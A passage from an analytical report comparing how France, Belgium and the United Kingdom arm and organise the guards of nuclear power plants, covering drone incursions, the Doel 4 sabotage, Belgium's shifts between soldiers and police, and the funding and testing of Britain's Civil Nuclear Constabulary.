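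France first responded with legislation. Deliberately flying over a prohibited zone could already bring a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros. A law of October 2016 required owners to register drones heavier than 800 grams and pilots to take training, and provided for electronic signals to identify these drones. These measures help the police to sort out careless hobbyists, but hostile pilots will not register their drones.

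In 2018 a senior security official, Pascal Bolot, told the inquiry that a drone detection system worked and that ministries now had to buy it for their sites. Equipment to bring down hostile drones was still under development.

By the mid-2020s French forces were using jammers against drones, and two incidents at military bases give some idea of how well these work. In December 2025 drones flew over the base of France's nuclear missile submarines. Ruitenberg (2025), in *Drones fly over French strategic nuclear submarine base, media report*, relayed a report in the newspaper *Libération* that the defenders had "neutralized" them and that the usual method was jamming. The navy had less success in October 2026, when large drones crossed the Toulon naval base and two other military sites at night. Loupia (2026), in *Brouillés en vain, des drones ont survolé de nuit la base navale*, reported that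 the defenders jammed the drones but recovered none. Investigators were still looking for the pilots.

Jamming mainly cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot or disrupts satellite navigation. A drone that follows a stored route does not need the radio link, and Pompili had already warned in 2018 that pilots could plan flights over nuclear plants with coordinates from the internet. The forces at Toulon were well prepared, because they were already holding an exercise to protect the harbour when the drones appeared. A platoon of fifty gendarmes at a power plant would probably not do better.

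## Belgium: from unarmed guards to soldiers, police and soldiers again

By the beginning of 2013, every working nuclear power plant in France had its own platoon of gendarmes, while unarmed private employees guarded seven reactors in Belgium. The Belgian government later deployed soldiers, then a new branch of the federal police, and in July 2025 soldiers again.

Belgium has two nuclear power plants: Doel, near Antwerp, with four reactors, and Tihange, near Liège, with three. Electrabel, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, operates both. Belgium also has nuclear sites around Mol, Dessel and Geel in the north, including a research centre, and at Fleurus in the south.

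### Unarmed guards and American complaints

Before 2016 the guards at the two plants could raise the alarm but relied on outside police to fight an attacker. In the IAEA's terms, Belgium had guards on site and a response force off site. American officials complained about this arrangement vigorously but privately, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation in Washington. Security drills had shown that intruders could get into many nuclear sites so quickly that police from elsewhere would struggle to arrive before the thieves left.

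The Americans were thinking mainly of theft, so their complaint applied more to the research sites than to the power plants, where sabotage is the larger worry.

Electrabel could not simply have armed its guards. Jan Jambon, then interior minister, explained in a parliamentary debate that the police have a monopoly on armed force in public places, and that weapons are the main thing that distinguishes their security work from that of private firms (Ben Hamou and Thiébaut, 2017, *Projet de loi relatif aux assistants et agents de sécurisation de police*, a report on the debate). Belgium is a clear example of the IAEA's point that national law decides who can provide a response force.

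### The sabotage of Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 someone working inside the Doel plant opened a valve and drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of reactor 4. Jean-Marc Nollet, who led the Greens in the Belgian parliament, described the incident under oath to Pompili's committee in Paris in 2018. About 65,000 litres of oil ran out at once. The turbine, which turns 3,000 times a minute, kept spinning without oil for 30 or 40 minutes and came off its axis. Nollet said it could have become a projectile and hit the nuclear part of the plant.

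Nollet opposes nuclear power, and the projectile is his worst-case scenario. But he sat on the parliamentary committee that examined nuclear incidents behind closed doors, so he knew more about the sabotage than most critics. He complained that officials always responded to such events with the reassurance that the problem affected only the non-nuclear part of the plant.

Nearly four years later, investigators had still not identified the culprit. The Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), Belgium's nuclear regulator, had at first said it could not imagine letting the reactor restart without knowing who did it and why, but it later allowed the restart without those answers. Doel 4 is now one of two Belgian reactors still running.

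Armed responders would not have prevented the sabotage. The saboteur worked at Doel, so no intruder set off an alarm, and opening a valve takes moments and looks like ordinary work. The first sign of trouble was presumably the loss of oil, by which time the saboteur had finished, so even a team in the next room would have been too late. Soldiers could not have identified the culprit afterwards among all the people with valid passes either, since detectives tried for years and failed.

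Other measures would have had a better chance. Electrabel's public page *Security* lists extra cameras on certain installations, staff training, and areas that nobody may enter alone. A second person in the turbine hall could have noticed the first handling the valve and questioned it. Everyone who works at a plant, including contractors, must also pass a government security check. Like the French checks, these would probably miss an employee with a clean record and a private grievance. Nollet told the committee that the plant had also had to deal with jihadists who later turned up in Syria.

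### The video of the official from Mol

In late November 2015, shortly after the terrorist attacks in Paris, Belgian police searched a suspect's house and found a video of the comings and goings of a senior official at the nuclear research centre in Mol. According to Nollet, a camera in front of the official's home had recorded the video, and two of the men who blew themselves up in Brussels the following March had collected the camera.

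Their aim is less clear. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Belgian regulators speculated the group might have planned to kidnap the official or a relative to get radioactive material from the centre. The material could have been used in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactivity with ordinary explosives. Such a bomb is far easier to make than a nuclear weapon and would cause panic and economic damage. Nollet went further and told the French committee, without explaining how he knew, that the men had intended to steal nuclear fuel for a bomb but had run out of time because police were closing in on their accomplices.

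The video proves that terrorists were interested in a person with access to nuclear material, but not that they had a plan for using that access. If they meant to take hostages, armed guards at the site would have been only a partial defence, because the kidnapping would have happened at someone's home and the hostage's relative might then have entered the site with a valid pass.

### The decisions of March 2016

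The government took its next steps in March 2016, the same month as the Brussels bombings, so their order is easy to confuse. The Brussels Times' *Army called in to protect Belgian nuclear plant* (2023), for example, wrongly places the soldiers' deployment after the attacks. A cabinet notice from September 2016, SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Prolongement du protocole pour la protection des sites nucléaires*, gives the dates of the March decisions.

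| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 December 2015 | Senior ministers approve a plan for the police that includes a new security directorate |
| 4 March 2016 | The cabinet decides to create a rapid armed response around nuclear sites, which only police may provide, and to use soldiers until the police are ready |
| 17 March 2016 | The government settles the practical terms |
| 19 March 2016 | A protocol takes effect under which the Federal Police bill Electrabel for protecting Doel and Tihange |
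| 22 March 2016 | Suicide bombers attack Brussels airport and a metro station |

The cabinet had therefore ordered 140 soldiers to the plants 18 days before the bombings. The Federal Police directed their work.

A government spokesman, Jose de Pierpont, told the Center for Public Integrity that the IAEA had suggested the deployment, that Electrabel had asked for it, and that the example of other countries had also influenced the government. The center also attributed the decision to publicity about American criticism, including an article of its own that NBC and *Foreign Policy* had also published. That may be right, but the center was judging its own influence. Before the decision, the interior minister had played down the risk of nuclear material being stolen.

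The bombings made it harder for the government to withdraw the soldiers. The protocol with Electrabel ran for three months at a time. The cabinet renewed it in June, and in September agreed to two further periods, until March 2017, on the grounds that the security situation had not changed. Jambon later told parliament that the attacks had made the new police directorate more necessary and urgent.

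In 2016 the government still expected a quick handover. The Brussels Times' *Belgium’s nuclear power stations soon to have anti-terrorist units* reported that specially trained police with semi-automatic weapons would replace the soldiers the following year. FANC's spokesman said the reactors already had specific security measures but called the extra help very welcome.

### A police force for guarding things

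The DAB, the directorate that was supposed to relieve the soldiers, is part of the Federal Police. It grew out of a review of police work that the government had promised in October 2014, before the Paris attacks and before anyone found the video. The reviewers wanted fully trained police officers to spend less time on jobs such as guarding embassies and moving prisoners. Cheaper staff with fewer powers could do these jobs, with one directorate organising the work instead of several.

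Guarding nuclear sites was a fairly small part of the DAB's work. Ben Hamou and Thiébaut list 1,600 full-time posts, of which 910 were for courts and prisoner transport and 331 for the nuclear sites. The rest covered Brussels airport, the royal palaces, NATO's military headquarters, other sensitive buildings, a reserve and the managers. If staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, 331 would have kept around 66 on duty at once across Doel, Tihange, Fleurus and the Mol area.

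The 331 police posts for nuclear sites were more than double the army's 140 soldiers, but the police were not necessarily planning a stronger guard. Their posts had to cover every shift, whereas the army's figure may have counted only the soldiers deployed at one time.

The bill gave DAB agents limited police powers. They could carry weapons and use force, search people, vehicles and buildings, check identities, seize objects, make administrative arrests and write official reports. These powers covered most of what guarding a power plant requires. An agent could shoot at an armed attacker or arrest a trespasser without calling the regular police.

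Jambon put the total cost at about 75 million euros a year, or around 47,000 euros per post. The government would need only 25 million in new funding, because it could transfer an existing budget from the justice ministry, and Engie and the airport company would pay their share. The parliamentary report does not list Engie's contribution separately. If nuclear posts cost the same as the average, 331 of them would have cost about 15.5 million euros a year.

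Members of parliament debating the bill in autumn 2017 mostly liked the idea but worried about finding staff. Jambon expected about 440 people to come from the justice ministry's security corps and perhaps 60 from the airport company. He also thought 150 soldiers a year was a realistic target. Koenraad Degroote, from Jambon's party, asked whether enough soldiers were interested, since nobody could make them transfer. Servais Verherstraeten, a Christian Democrat, thought the directorate's success would depend on making the jobs attractive.

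They were right to worry. The DAB opened on 1 January 2019, and early figures that the next interior minister gave parliament put its strength at 658, or 41 per cent of the plan. More than half had come from the justice ministry's corps, and only 32 soldiers had joined. A police union representative blamed the unit's public image, not its budget, according to The Brussels Times' *New federal police security management unit is shorthanded*. People who join the police to investigate crimes may not want to spend years moving prisoners or guarding sites.

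### The long handover and the return to Doel

The cabinet had ordered the deployment as a stopgap, but it lasted six years and nine months, much longer than planned, because the DAB was short of people. The Belgian armed forces called the mission Operation Spring Guardian. The police took over at Tihange in 2019 and at Doel in 2022, and the operation ended on 31 December 2022.

By then, soldiers had left the airports, railway stations and European institutions they had also guarded, and the nuclear sites were the last they left. When the interior minister, Annelies Verlinden, announced the handover to parliament, Belga News Agency's *Belgian police takes over security of nuclear sites from military* described it as the end of eight years of military protection for critical infrastructure.

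Soldiers returned to Doel four months later, at the beginning of May 2023, and guarded it until 1 May 2024, while the police continued to guard Tihange. The Federal Police had asked the army to take over guard duty at Doel because they wanted more officers to search for cocaine in the nearby port of Antwerp. The Brussels Times reported that this freed about 50 officers.

| Period | Armed force at Doel | Armed force at Tihange |
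|---|---|---|
| Before March 2016 | None on site | None on site |
| March 2016 to 2019 | Soldiers | Soldiers |
| 2019 to 2022 | Soldiers | DAB |
| January to April 2023 | DAB | DAB |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | Soldiers | DAB |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | DAB | DAB |
| Since July 2025 | Soldiers | Soldiers |

Private guards have controlled access to the plants throughout, but the armed force at Doel has changed five times in less than ten years. After 2016, the government moved people according to where it was short of police. None of these later changes followed an attack on a plant or a published finding that the people on duty were performing poorly. In 2023 the regulator told the newspaper *L'Écho* that the threat behind the original deployment had subsided.

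### Operation Vigilant Protector

The same shortage led a new coalition government to decide on 11 April 2025 to send soldiers back to the nuclear sites. Interior minister Bernard Quintin and defence minister Theo Francken signed a protocol on 10 June, and Operation Vigilant Protector began at Doel and Tihange on 1 July. Soldiers were to take over at Mol, Geel and Dessel on 1 December and at Fleurus on 1 April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Military personnel to secure nuclear sites from 1 July* (2025).

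The ministries expected to free about 200 police officers, mostly to improve security in Brussels, according to The Brussels Times' *Military personnel to secure Belgium's nuclear sites* (2025). That is far fewer than the 331 nuclear posts in the 2017 plan. The DAB was still so short of staff that fully trained inspectors were doing work meant for its agents, the waste of skills the directorate was supposed to end.

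Two police unions activated a strike notice. In The Brussels Times' *Federal police up in arms over the transfer of nuclear safety*, they complained that nobody had consulted them and warned that years of expertise would disappear. Officers who had chosen to guard nuclear plants might have to transport prisoners or patrol ports instead. Some had left the army and joined the police to do this job, and soldiers were now replacing them.

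The Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Plan d'opérations 2026 Défense* (2025) reproduces the armed forces' timetable for 2026, which still included both later dates at the end of 2025. It is uncertain whether the armed forces kept to it. Belgian Defence's web page on the operation still describes the extension to Mol, Dessel, Geel and Fleurus as yet to come, which could mean that the extension was delayed or that the page is out of date.

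In March 2026 Francken told parliament that 50 soldiers were guarding nuclear sites, while the protocol had mentioned between 200 and 300. Both figures could be right if 50 is the number on duty at a given moment, since filling 50 posts round the clock takes about 250 people. But 50 is not many for two power plants, let alone four areas.

The soldiers were still there in late 2026. In November, Francken named the nuclear plants among the places in Belgium that the army regularly helped to protect, Business AM's *Francken et Quintin parviennent à un accord provisoire* (2026) reported. He has also announced a territorial reserve, which was to take over the nuclear sites within two years of the 2025 protocol, by around mid-2027.

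Reservists might suit a temporary job. When the government first sent soldiers to Doel and Tihange, the law required all the reactors to close by 2025, so a temporary guard made some sense. Parliament repealed that law in May 2025. Five of the seven reactors have closed, but the government wants Doel 4 and Tihange 3 to run until 2045.

### What soldiers may do until the police arrive

The soldiers at the plants depend on the police for their authority. In 2016 the cabinet declared that only the police could hold an armed response capacity, then provided it with soldiers placed under the Federal Police. SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Accord de protocole relatif à la sécurisation de sites nucléaires* (2025) likewise describes the soldiers under the 2025 protocol as supporting the police in an armed response at sites that use, produce or store nuclear material.

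According to Belgian Defence, the soldiers intervene at once if there is an incident, while waiting for the police. The rules for Operation Urban Shield, in which soldiers patrol railway and metro stations in Brussels, give a better idea of what this involves. Belgian Defence says soldiers there may take temporary measures to protect people and secure the place until enough police have arrived. They always work under police direction and responsibility.

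If a protester climbed the fence at Tihange, a DAB agent could search them, make an administrative arrest and write the report. Soldiers working under the Urban Shield rules could secure the area, but would have to wait for someone with the power to do those things.

Powers of arrest and search matter less if attackers have rifles, because the soldiers' task would be to keep them away from the reactor. The soldiers would still need to know in advance when they may shoot and who gives the order, since an attack might last ten minutes and the police might take twenty to arrive. Being "under police direction" would not help much if the nearest police commander were in Liège. The protocol may well cover this in detail, but the public descriptions do not.

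Some politicians want soldiers to have powers of their own. The MR (2025), a French-speaking liberal party in the government, argued in September 2025 that soldiers on the streets needed a "real" capacity to intervene, as in France, and that parliament should change the law by summer 2026. The party was concerned more with shootings in Brussels than with nuclear plants, and it still wanted soldiers to support the police, not replace them.

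Francken's answer is a "Defence Codex", a law that would set out when soldiers may act within Belgium independently of the police. The government hoped to finish the text by the end of 2025, but in March 2026 he admitted that it was still a draft (The Brussels Times, *Soldiers to begin guard duty from Monday, starting with synagogues*). He still had to negotiate with the trade unions, get the opinion of the Council of State (which checks draft laws) and win a vote in parliament.

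A code would help the soldiers, who without one carry loaded weapons under an arrangement between two ministries. It would also make it easier for governments to keep using soldiers as guards. A defence minister who wants them back can currently argue that guarding buildings is legally a job for the police, and a code might weaken that argument.

### Soldiers or police

Speed is the best argument for using soldiers. They arrived within weeks, while the DAB, which ministers approved in December 2015, was not in charge of both plants until the end of 2022. The army can order people to Doel, but the DAB had to find people who wanted to work there.

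Soldiers may also know more about fighting. Tim Vandenput, a liberal member of parliament, pointed out in the 2017 debate that soldiers had learned about terrorism in Afghanistan and Mali, and police had much less such experience. But he thought that standing guard was demotivating the army, and that the country might end up paying both soldiers and the DAB for the same work.

The first objection to using soldiers is about training. The IAEA recommends that responders know the site and understand radiation protection, which takes time to learn. Belgian Defence draws its nuclear guards from all branches of the armed forces, so they are not necessarily infantry. It also rotates them, whereas a DAB agent could work at the same plant for years. The unions are probably right that a soldier on a short posting will not know the buildings as well, though they have an interest in arguing that their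 members' experience is irreplaceable.

Guard duty also strains the army. When soldiers began guarding synagogues and Jewish schools in March 2026, Francken allowed for up to 200 on duty at once, which in practice required 600 because of rotations. At the same rate, the 50 at nuclear sites would require another 150. Urban Shield added about 30 soldiers in April, and the cabinet extended it by six months in September, as The Brussels Times' *Federal government extends the military's presence on the streets* (2026) reported. Soldiers on these duties have less time for military training, while the war in Ukraine has made defending NATO territory the army's main concern.

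Members of parliament from several parties made this point to Francken. Axel Weydts, of a coalition party, warned about the burden on military units and cited it as a reason not to send troops to the Middle East. Annick Ponthier of the far-right Vlaams Belang called the deployment a temporary fix for a lack of police. Francken conceded that the army was already heavily burdened.

A comparison of how the forces performed in force-on-force exercises at the same plant would be useful, but the public debate has gone on without one. The published record does show that the DAB failed to recruit enough people, which higher pay or a better career might have fixed. We can learn little from that failure about how well its agents would have fought.

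Belgium could have copied France, where each PSPG has military training and police powers and stays at one plant. The two ministers are now discussing "Gendarmerie 2.0", a force a little closer to that model. It would have a core of about 100 people under the Interior Ministry, and the army could provide up to 400. The main military union supports the idea, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian military union backs proposal for new police-military force* (2026). However, the ministers proposed it after violent demonstrations in Liège and Brussels, as a mobile unit for riots rather than a permanent guard for power plants.

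### Drones over Doel

In November 2025, four months after soldiers returned to Doel, witnesses saw three drones over the plant shortly before ten o'clock on a Sunday evening. Flying there is illegal. Engie confirmed the sighting to Belga News Agency and reported no effect on operations, according to the agency's *Drones sighted over Doel nuclear plant*.

Drones had already interrupted flights at Brussels and Liège airports that week and flown over several military sites. Earlier in the month, Francken had described drone flights near the Kleine-Brogel air base, which probably houses American nuclear weapons, as coordinated and similar to a spying operation. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response* explains that federal prosecutors got involved because of possible foreign interference. None of this identifies who flew the drones over Doel.

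Luc Pauwels, an energy expert, told the broadcaster VRT that the reactors could withstand large passenger jets, so drones did not endanger their structure. Nollet had told the French inquiry in 2018 that the three oldest reactors, which have since closed, would not survive a deliberate jet crash. A drone can still help an attacker by filming where the soldiers stand and when they change shifts.

The soldiers could do little about that with rifles. Belgium's specialists were a Federal Police team of 30, with equipment to detect and stop hostile drones. The team had not acted when drones closed Brussels Airport a few days earlier. Afterwards it put up detection antennas near the main airports, the army quietly began to help, and Britain sent troops and equipment.

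### Who pays

In 2016 the police charged Electrabel for protecting Doel and Tihange. A year later the government still counted on money from Engie for the DAB. But when the cabinet announced the 2025 protocol, it did not mention who would pay for the soldiers. Electrabel may still be paying, or the defence budget may be covering the cost. The 2016 agreement with Electrabel never covered the research sites.

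The Belgian state is trying to buy the plants. It already owns half of Doel 4 and Tihange 3, the two reactors still running, through a joint venture with Engie. In April 2026 the two sides began negotiating the sale of all seven reactors, along with their staff and the duty to dismantle the reactors. They missed target dates of 1 October and 4 November, and have given themselves until 12 December. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) quotes a joint statement admitting "significant differences", above all over the price. The prime minister, Bart De Wever, has prepared draft laws to force the plants' nationalisation if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

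If the state becomes the sole owner, it will pay for the guards whichever budget it uses, much as the French state does when its own power company reimburses the gendarmerie. A separate bill for the guards would still be useful. The police asked for soldiers at Doel in 2023 because they needed 50 officers elsewhere, and soldiers look cheap to an interior minister if the defence ministry pays for them.

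## The United Kingdom: a dedicated armed police force

Unlike Belgium's DAB, Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC), which began work in 2005, has nuclear protection as its main job. EDF runs Britain's working nuclear power stations and pays for the CNC officers there, as it does for gendarmes at its French plants.

### From the Atomic Energy Authority's constables to a separate force

Before 2005, the armed officers at British civil nuclear sites worked for the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the state body that ran the country's early nuclear programme. They were special constables under a 1923 law, which gave them powers at premises the UKAEA controlled. Other organisations also ran nuclear sites, so Parliament extended their powers with a 2001 clause that counted every civil nuclear site as UKAEA premises. Better Regulation's *Atomic Energy Authority special constables* reproduces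 the clause.

In July 2002 the government announced in a White Paper on cleaning up old nuclear sites that the constabulary would leave the UKAEA. The Energy Act 2004 provided for the change, which took effect on 1 April 2005. According to Potter's *Civil Nuclear Constabulary replaces UKAEA police* (2005), the new force reported to a new, independent police authority.

The main reason was probably independence from the UKAEA, which operated nuclear sites itself. Because it also employed the police who guarded other operators' sites, it could in principle have put its own sites first.

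The alternatives to a dedicated force were not very promising. British law gives private companies almost no way to arm their guards with the weapons the job requires. Most local police officers do not carry guns, and those who do have a whole county to cover. Britain already had trained nuclear constables, so it was easier to give them a new employer than to build a force from nothing, as Belgium later tried to do. The administrative separation from the UKAEA was slow, and most CNC officers were still in its pension scheme in the summer of 2026, with a move planned for that October.

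The employer is now the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, a public body whose members the energy secretary appoints. According to the explanatory notes to the *Energy Act 2004*, some members were expected to be independent and others to come from the nuclear industry. In March 2026 there were five independent members, including the chair, and four industry members, from EDF and the companies that run Sellafield and Dounreay. The companies that pay for the police therefore help to oversee them but cannot outvote the independent members.

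### Where officers have police powers, and when they may shoot

The Act gives the Civil Nuclear Constabulary two primary jobs. It protects licensed nuclear sites, except those mainly for defence, and safeguards nuclear material "in Great Britain and elsewhere". "Elsewhere" includes the sea, where some officers work. In 2025/26 the force's Strategic Escort Group sailed with a shipment of nuclear material from France to Japan.

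Under the *Energy Act 2004*, CNC officers have the full powers of a police constable on civil nuclear sites and within 5 kilometres of them. They also have these powers wherever they need to go to protect material in transit, or to chase someone they reasonably believe has stolen or interfered with material in their care. Their powers extend across Great Britain for any purpose connected with these duties.

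Near a site, an officer can stop someone who is photographing the fence, question them and, where a specific law allows it, search them or their vehicle. The government's guidance, *Use of stop and search by the Civil Nuclear Constabulary*, explains what people can ask for afterwards, such as a copy of the search record.

Officers at nuclear sites have no special legal power to shoot. In England and Wales, the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows anyone to use force that is reasonable in the circumstances to prevent a crime. Under human rights law, lethal force must also be absolutely necessary. Scottish common law leads to much the same result. Each officer must justify their own shots, and an order from a superior is not sufficient justification.

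An intruder's presence inside the fence is therefore not enough to justify shooting, although it can be under the "castle" approach that Pompili described. The decision is hard when someone is running towards a vital area with a heavy bag, because the officer has only a second or two to decide whether it holds explosives or a protest banner. The law judges the officer on what they honestly believed at that moment, which protects an officer who makes an understandable mistake.

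The CNC trains its officers for such decisions to the same national standards as other armed police, under a licence from the College of Policing, the professional body for policing in England and Wales. The CNC's chief constable, Simon Chesterman, also leads on armed policing for all British chief constables, so he helps shape the policy his own officers follow.

### Who does what at a British site

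The operator is responsible for overall security. It designs and maintains the fences, sensors and doors, employs the unarmed guards, and writes a site security plan. The plan specifies how much armed policing the site needs, which determines how much the operator pays the CNC.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must approve the plan. Its inspectors follow guides such as ONR's *Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) Response Force*, which leaves the operator to work out its own arrangements and then show that they are adequate. This is close to what the IAEA calls a performance-based approach. An operator that installs stronger barriers can argue that it needs fewer officers, which gives it some influence over what it pays for policing, although the regulator can refuse.

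In the IAEA's terms, the operator provides the guards and the CNC is the on-site response force. If terrorists got in, the CNC would have to defend the material or equipment they were after and, if that failed, take it back.

The local police take charge if an incident spreads beyond the site or turns into a wider emergency. The CNC's 13 sites lie in the areas of ten local forces, so its officers need to know their colleagues in all ten. At Sellafield, the large complex in north-west England where Britain stores most of its plutonium, the services share a control centre staffed day and night. In March 2026 CNC officers from Dungeness also practised with Kent Police at the Channel Tunnel, an unfamiliar place for both forces to fight.

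### What the operators get for their money

At the end of March 2026 the CNC employed just over 1,800 people, of whom about 1,400 were police officers. They worked at nine nuclear sites, four other sites and three firearms training centres. If every officer guarded a site, with the usual five people per post, about 275 could be on duty at once, or about 21 per site. The true average is lower because some officers teach, escort shipments or work at headquarters. Sellafield surely has far more officers than a small site like Harwell.

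The Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) shows a force that is growing quickly, with some signs of strain.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | £154.1 million | £178.7 million |
| Average full-time staff | 1,614 | 1,782 |
| Police officers leaving | 9% | 7% |
| Reported injuries | 97 | 119 |
| Reported cases of work stress | 29 | 54 |

Spending averages about £100,000 per employee, including weapons, vehicles, buildings and training. For 2026/27, the authority has approved £194.5 million, plus £14.1 million for capital projects.

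Operators paid £145.2 million of the 2025/26 bill for policing nuclear sites and escorting material. The Energy Act lets the force recover its costs from them, so EDF and the other operators have little scope to negotiate once ONR has approved a plan. The energy department gives the force interest-free loans for large purchases, which the operators repay over the life of the equipment. The government bears very little of the cost.

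Recruits spend two years as apprentices, with firearms training at Bisley in southern England, Griffin Park in Cumbria or Dounreay in the far north of Scotland. More than 100 trained as apprentices in 2025/26, and over 80 per cent of recruits passed the initial course. Replacing an experienced officer takes more than a few weeks, because a new one first needs vetting and training.

The force measures its readiness by "deployability", roughly the share of officers who are available and qualified for armed duty. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's *Annual Business Plan 2026/27* (2026) sets targets of 90 per cent of the officers employed and 80 per cent of all posts, including vacant ones. A unit with 100 posts but only 88 officers would meet both targets if 80 of them were ready for armed duty.

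Deployability stayed above 90 per cent throughout 2025/26, which is reassuring, but an operator needs to know whether enough armed officers were on site every night. A third target, fewer than 24 "core capability shortfalls" a year, addresses this more directly. A shortfall is presumably an occasion when a site had fewer officers or skills than its plan required. If so, the force would accept nearly two a month across all its sites. It did not publish the number of shortfalls with its other results for the year.

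The rise in stress is harder to interpret. The force says managers must now file a report whenever someone is off sick with work stress, which would raise the figure even if nobody felt worse. It links 12 of the 54 cases to the end of policing at two sites and the relocation of a training team. Without those 12, the number still rose by almost half, while the workforce grew by a tenth. Officers took an average of 7.9 days of sick leave, against a target of 7, and stress was the most common cause.

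Fewer officers are leaving. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority attributes this both to its efforts to keep people and to a shortage of openings elsewhere in policing, so some of those who stayed may have wanted to leave.

### Exercises in front of the regulator

Every nuclear site has a programme that tests the design of its defences and how the armed response works in practice. The most important tests are the annual demonstration exercises, in which the operator and the CNC have to show ONR that the approved security plan works. They are the nearest British equivalent to the force-on-force exercises the IAEA recommends.

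In 2025/26 the CNC reported "100% success" in delivering its part of these exercises, and ONR graded all of them "Adequate". The force's target is for ONR to make no recommendations requiring improvement.

This is better evidence than France or Belgium has published. ONR does not train the officers, whereas the GIGN trains French platoons and grades them. ONR has also been willing to criticise the CNC, as it did over computer security in the same year. A force that could not find its way around a reactor building, or took twenty minutes to arrive, would presumably fail.

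"Adequate", though, could be the best grade available or a bare pass. The phrase "our part" also does not cover how the operators did, which matters because a quick police response is no use if the alarm station sends officers to the wrong building.

The number of exercises is also small. Suppose ONR watches one a year at each of the nine nuclear sites. A force that would fail one exercise in ten has a 39 per cent chance of passing all nine, and one that would fail one in four still has a chance of about 8 per cent. An excellent force would be expected to pass all nine, but a merely decent one would quite often do so too.

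The difficulty of the exercises is secret, though it matters more than the pass rate. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pretend attackers were three people with pistols or a dozen with explosives and help from an employee. A team in the CNC also helps to design the exercises, so colleagues of the officers being tested help to set the test. There are practical reasons for this, since somebody has to make sure that nobody gets hurt and that enough officers remain to guard the real site.

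Publishing the scenarios would help real attackers. ONR could publish less sensitive facts, such as how many exercises it watched, which grades it can give and how many sites needed a second attempt. These facts would let the public tell a demanding test from a formality without revealing where officers are posted.

The national police inspectorate visits the CNC less often than ordinary forces and did not inspect it in 2025/26. In July 2026 the government announced that the energy department would take over sponsorship of the regulator from the work and pensions department that August, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The energy department also sponsors the CNC and wants to build more reactors, so the same minister now has an interest in the regulator, the police and the industry, although ONR will still make its own decisions.

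### Gas sites and ferries

Until 2023 the CNC could do little outside the nuclear industry. In July 2021 the government began to consider changing this, as Thompson (2021) reported in *Government considers expanded role for Civil Nuclear Constabulary*. The government wanted to use the officers' expertise to protect other infrastructure, and to make it easier for them to help other police forces after a terrorist attack.

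The Energy Act 2023 amended the 2004 Act to allow this. The energy secretary must approve the extra work, and officers then have full police powers wherever they do it. The work can be outside the energy sector, so the energy secretary could in principle approve armed policing at a port or a data centre.

One of the first jobs put armed CNC officers on cross-Channel ferries for three months at the Home Office's request, with help from the ferry company DFDS and Kent Police, according to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). The force still has authority to do this on British-flagged ferries and says it is ready to return.

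The larger change came on 1 April 2025, when the CNC took over four sites on Britain's gas network from the Ministry of Defence Police: St Fergus and Garlogie in north-east Scotland, Easington in Yorkshire and Bacton in Norfolk. More than 100 officers transferred to the CNC with the sites, and the force reached what it calls full operating capability there during the following year.

The CNC has a more limited job at gas sites than at nuclear sites, where it must "defend" and "deny", and recover anything it loses. At a gas site it looks for suspicious behaviour, deters attackers by being visibly armed, and helps the local police respond to an attack, all "within existing resources". An explosion at a gas terminal could kill people and cut off heating, but it would not contaminate a region, so a lower standard of protection is defensible.

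The gas industry pays for the force's work at gas sites. In letters issued under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, the energy secretary specifies which costs the force can recover for each site. The bill came to £23.7 million in 2025/26, or almost £6 million per site, including some one-off costs of the transfer. Part of that money goes towards training centres and headquarters, which the nuclear operators would otherwise fund alone.

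### Whether other work weakens nuclear protection

An operator that pays for armed police might reasonably object if those officers kept leaving for other duties. The gas sites are a weak example of this, since they came with their own officers and funding. But all the sites share instructors and firing ranges. Griffin Park has added evening and weekend sessions, and the extra officers for the gas sites increased the amount of training. The force was already short of suitable firearms training facilities in southern England, a shortage it rated among its most serious corporate risks in March 2026.

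The CNC's role in reinforcing other police forces is more worrying. The force provides more than 60 per cent of the extra armed officers that British police can call on in an emergency. These officers belong to the Strategic Armed Policing Reserve, which UK Defence Journal says is used during major incidents and national security operations.

In an ordinary year this takes very little time. CNC officers worked just over 150 shifts on such deployments in 2025/26. Keeping one officer at a post around the clock takes 730 twelve-hour shifts a year, so the total would be small even if several officers worked each of the 150. Helping other forces brought in about £0.1 million, less than a thousandth of the CNC's income. Officers also supported the state visits of Presidents Macron and Trump, which police can plan months ahead.

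After a large terrorist attack, police chiefs would immediately want armed officers in city centres, and nuclear operators would want more of the same officers at their sites. Off-duty officers could fill the gap for a few days, but they would tire. The force lists both 24-hour site protection and surge support for other police among its core tasks, but it has not said publicly how many officers it would refuse to release.

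The CNC responds that nuclear protection comes first and has not suffered, citing its deployability figures and exercise results. In its risk register, it places the likelihood that it will be unable to deter, defend against or respond to threats in the lowest of five bands.

The CNC also argues that other work will help it keep good officers. Britain's old reactors are closing before the new ones open. CNC policing ended at Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B in 2025/26, and Harwell is next, while the dates for the next generation of reactors are uncertain. Officers from Hinkley Point B could move next door to Hinkley Point C, which is still under construction, but most closing sites have no new plant nearby. If the force shrank with every closure, it would lose trained people it will need again in the 2030s. Other work keeps them occupied until then, and probably relieves the boredom of guard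 duty.

Officers' career prospects are a good argument for guarding the gas sites, which provide steady work with separate funding. They do little to justify the surge, because an officer sent to central London cannot guard Sellafield on the same night.

Drones are a more immediate gap. The force's 2024–27 strategy includes deciding what it needs to use drones itself and to counter hostile ones. In spring 2026, with a year of the strategy left, this work was still listed as unfinished. By then, drones had flown over nuclear sites in France and Belgium.

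### Lost documents and an enforcement letter

The CNC recorded 26 security breaches and incidents of its own in 2025/26, down from 35 the year before. Minor incidents fell from 17 to 4, but the total for all other categories rose from 18 to 22.

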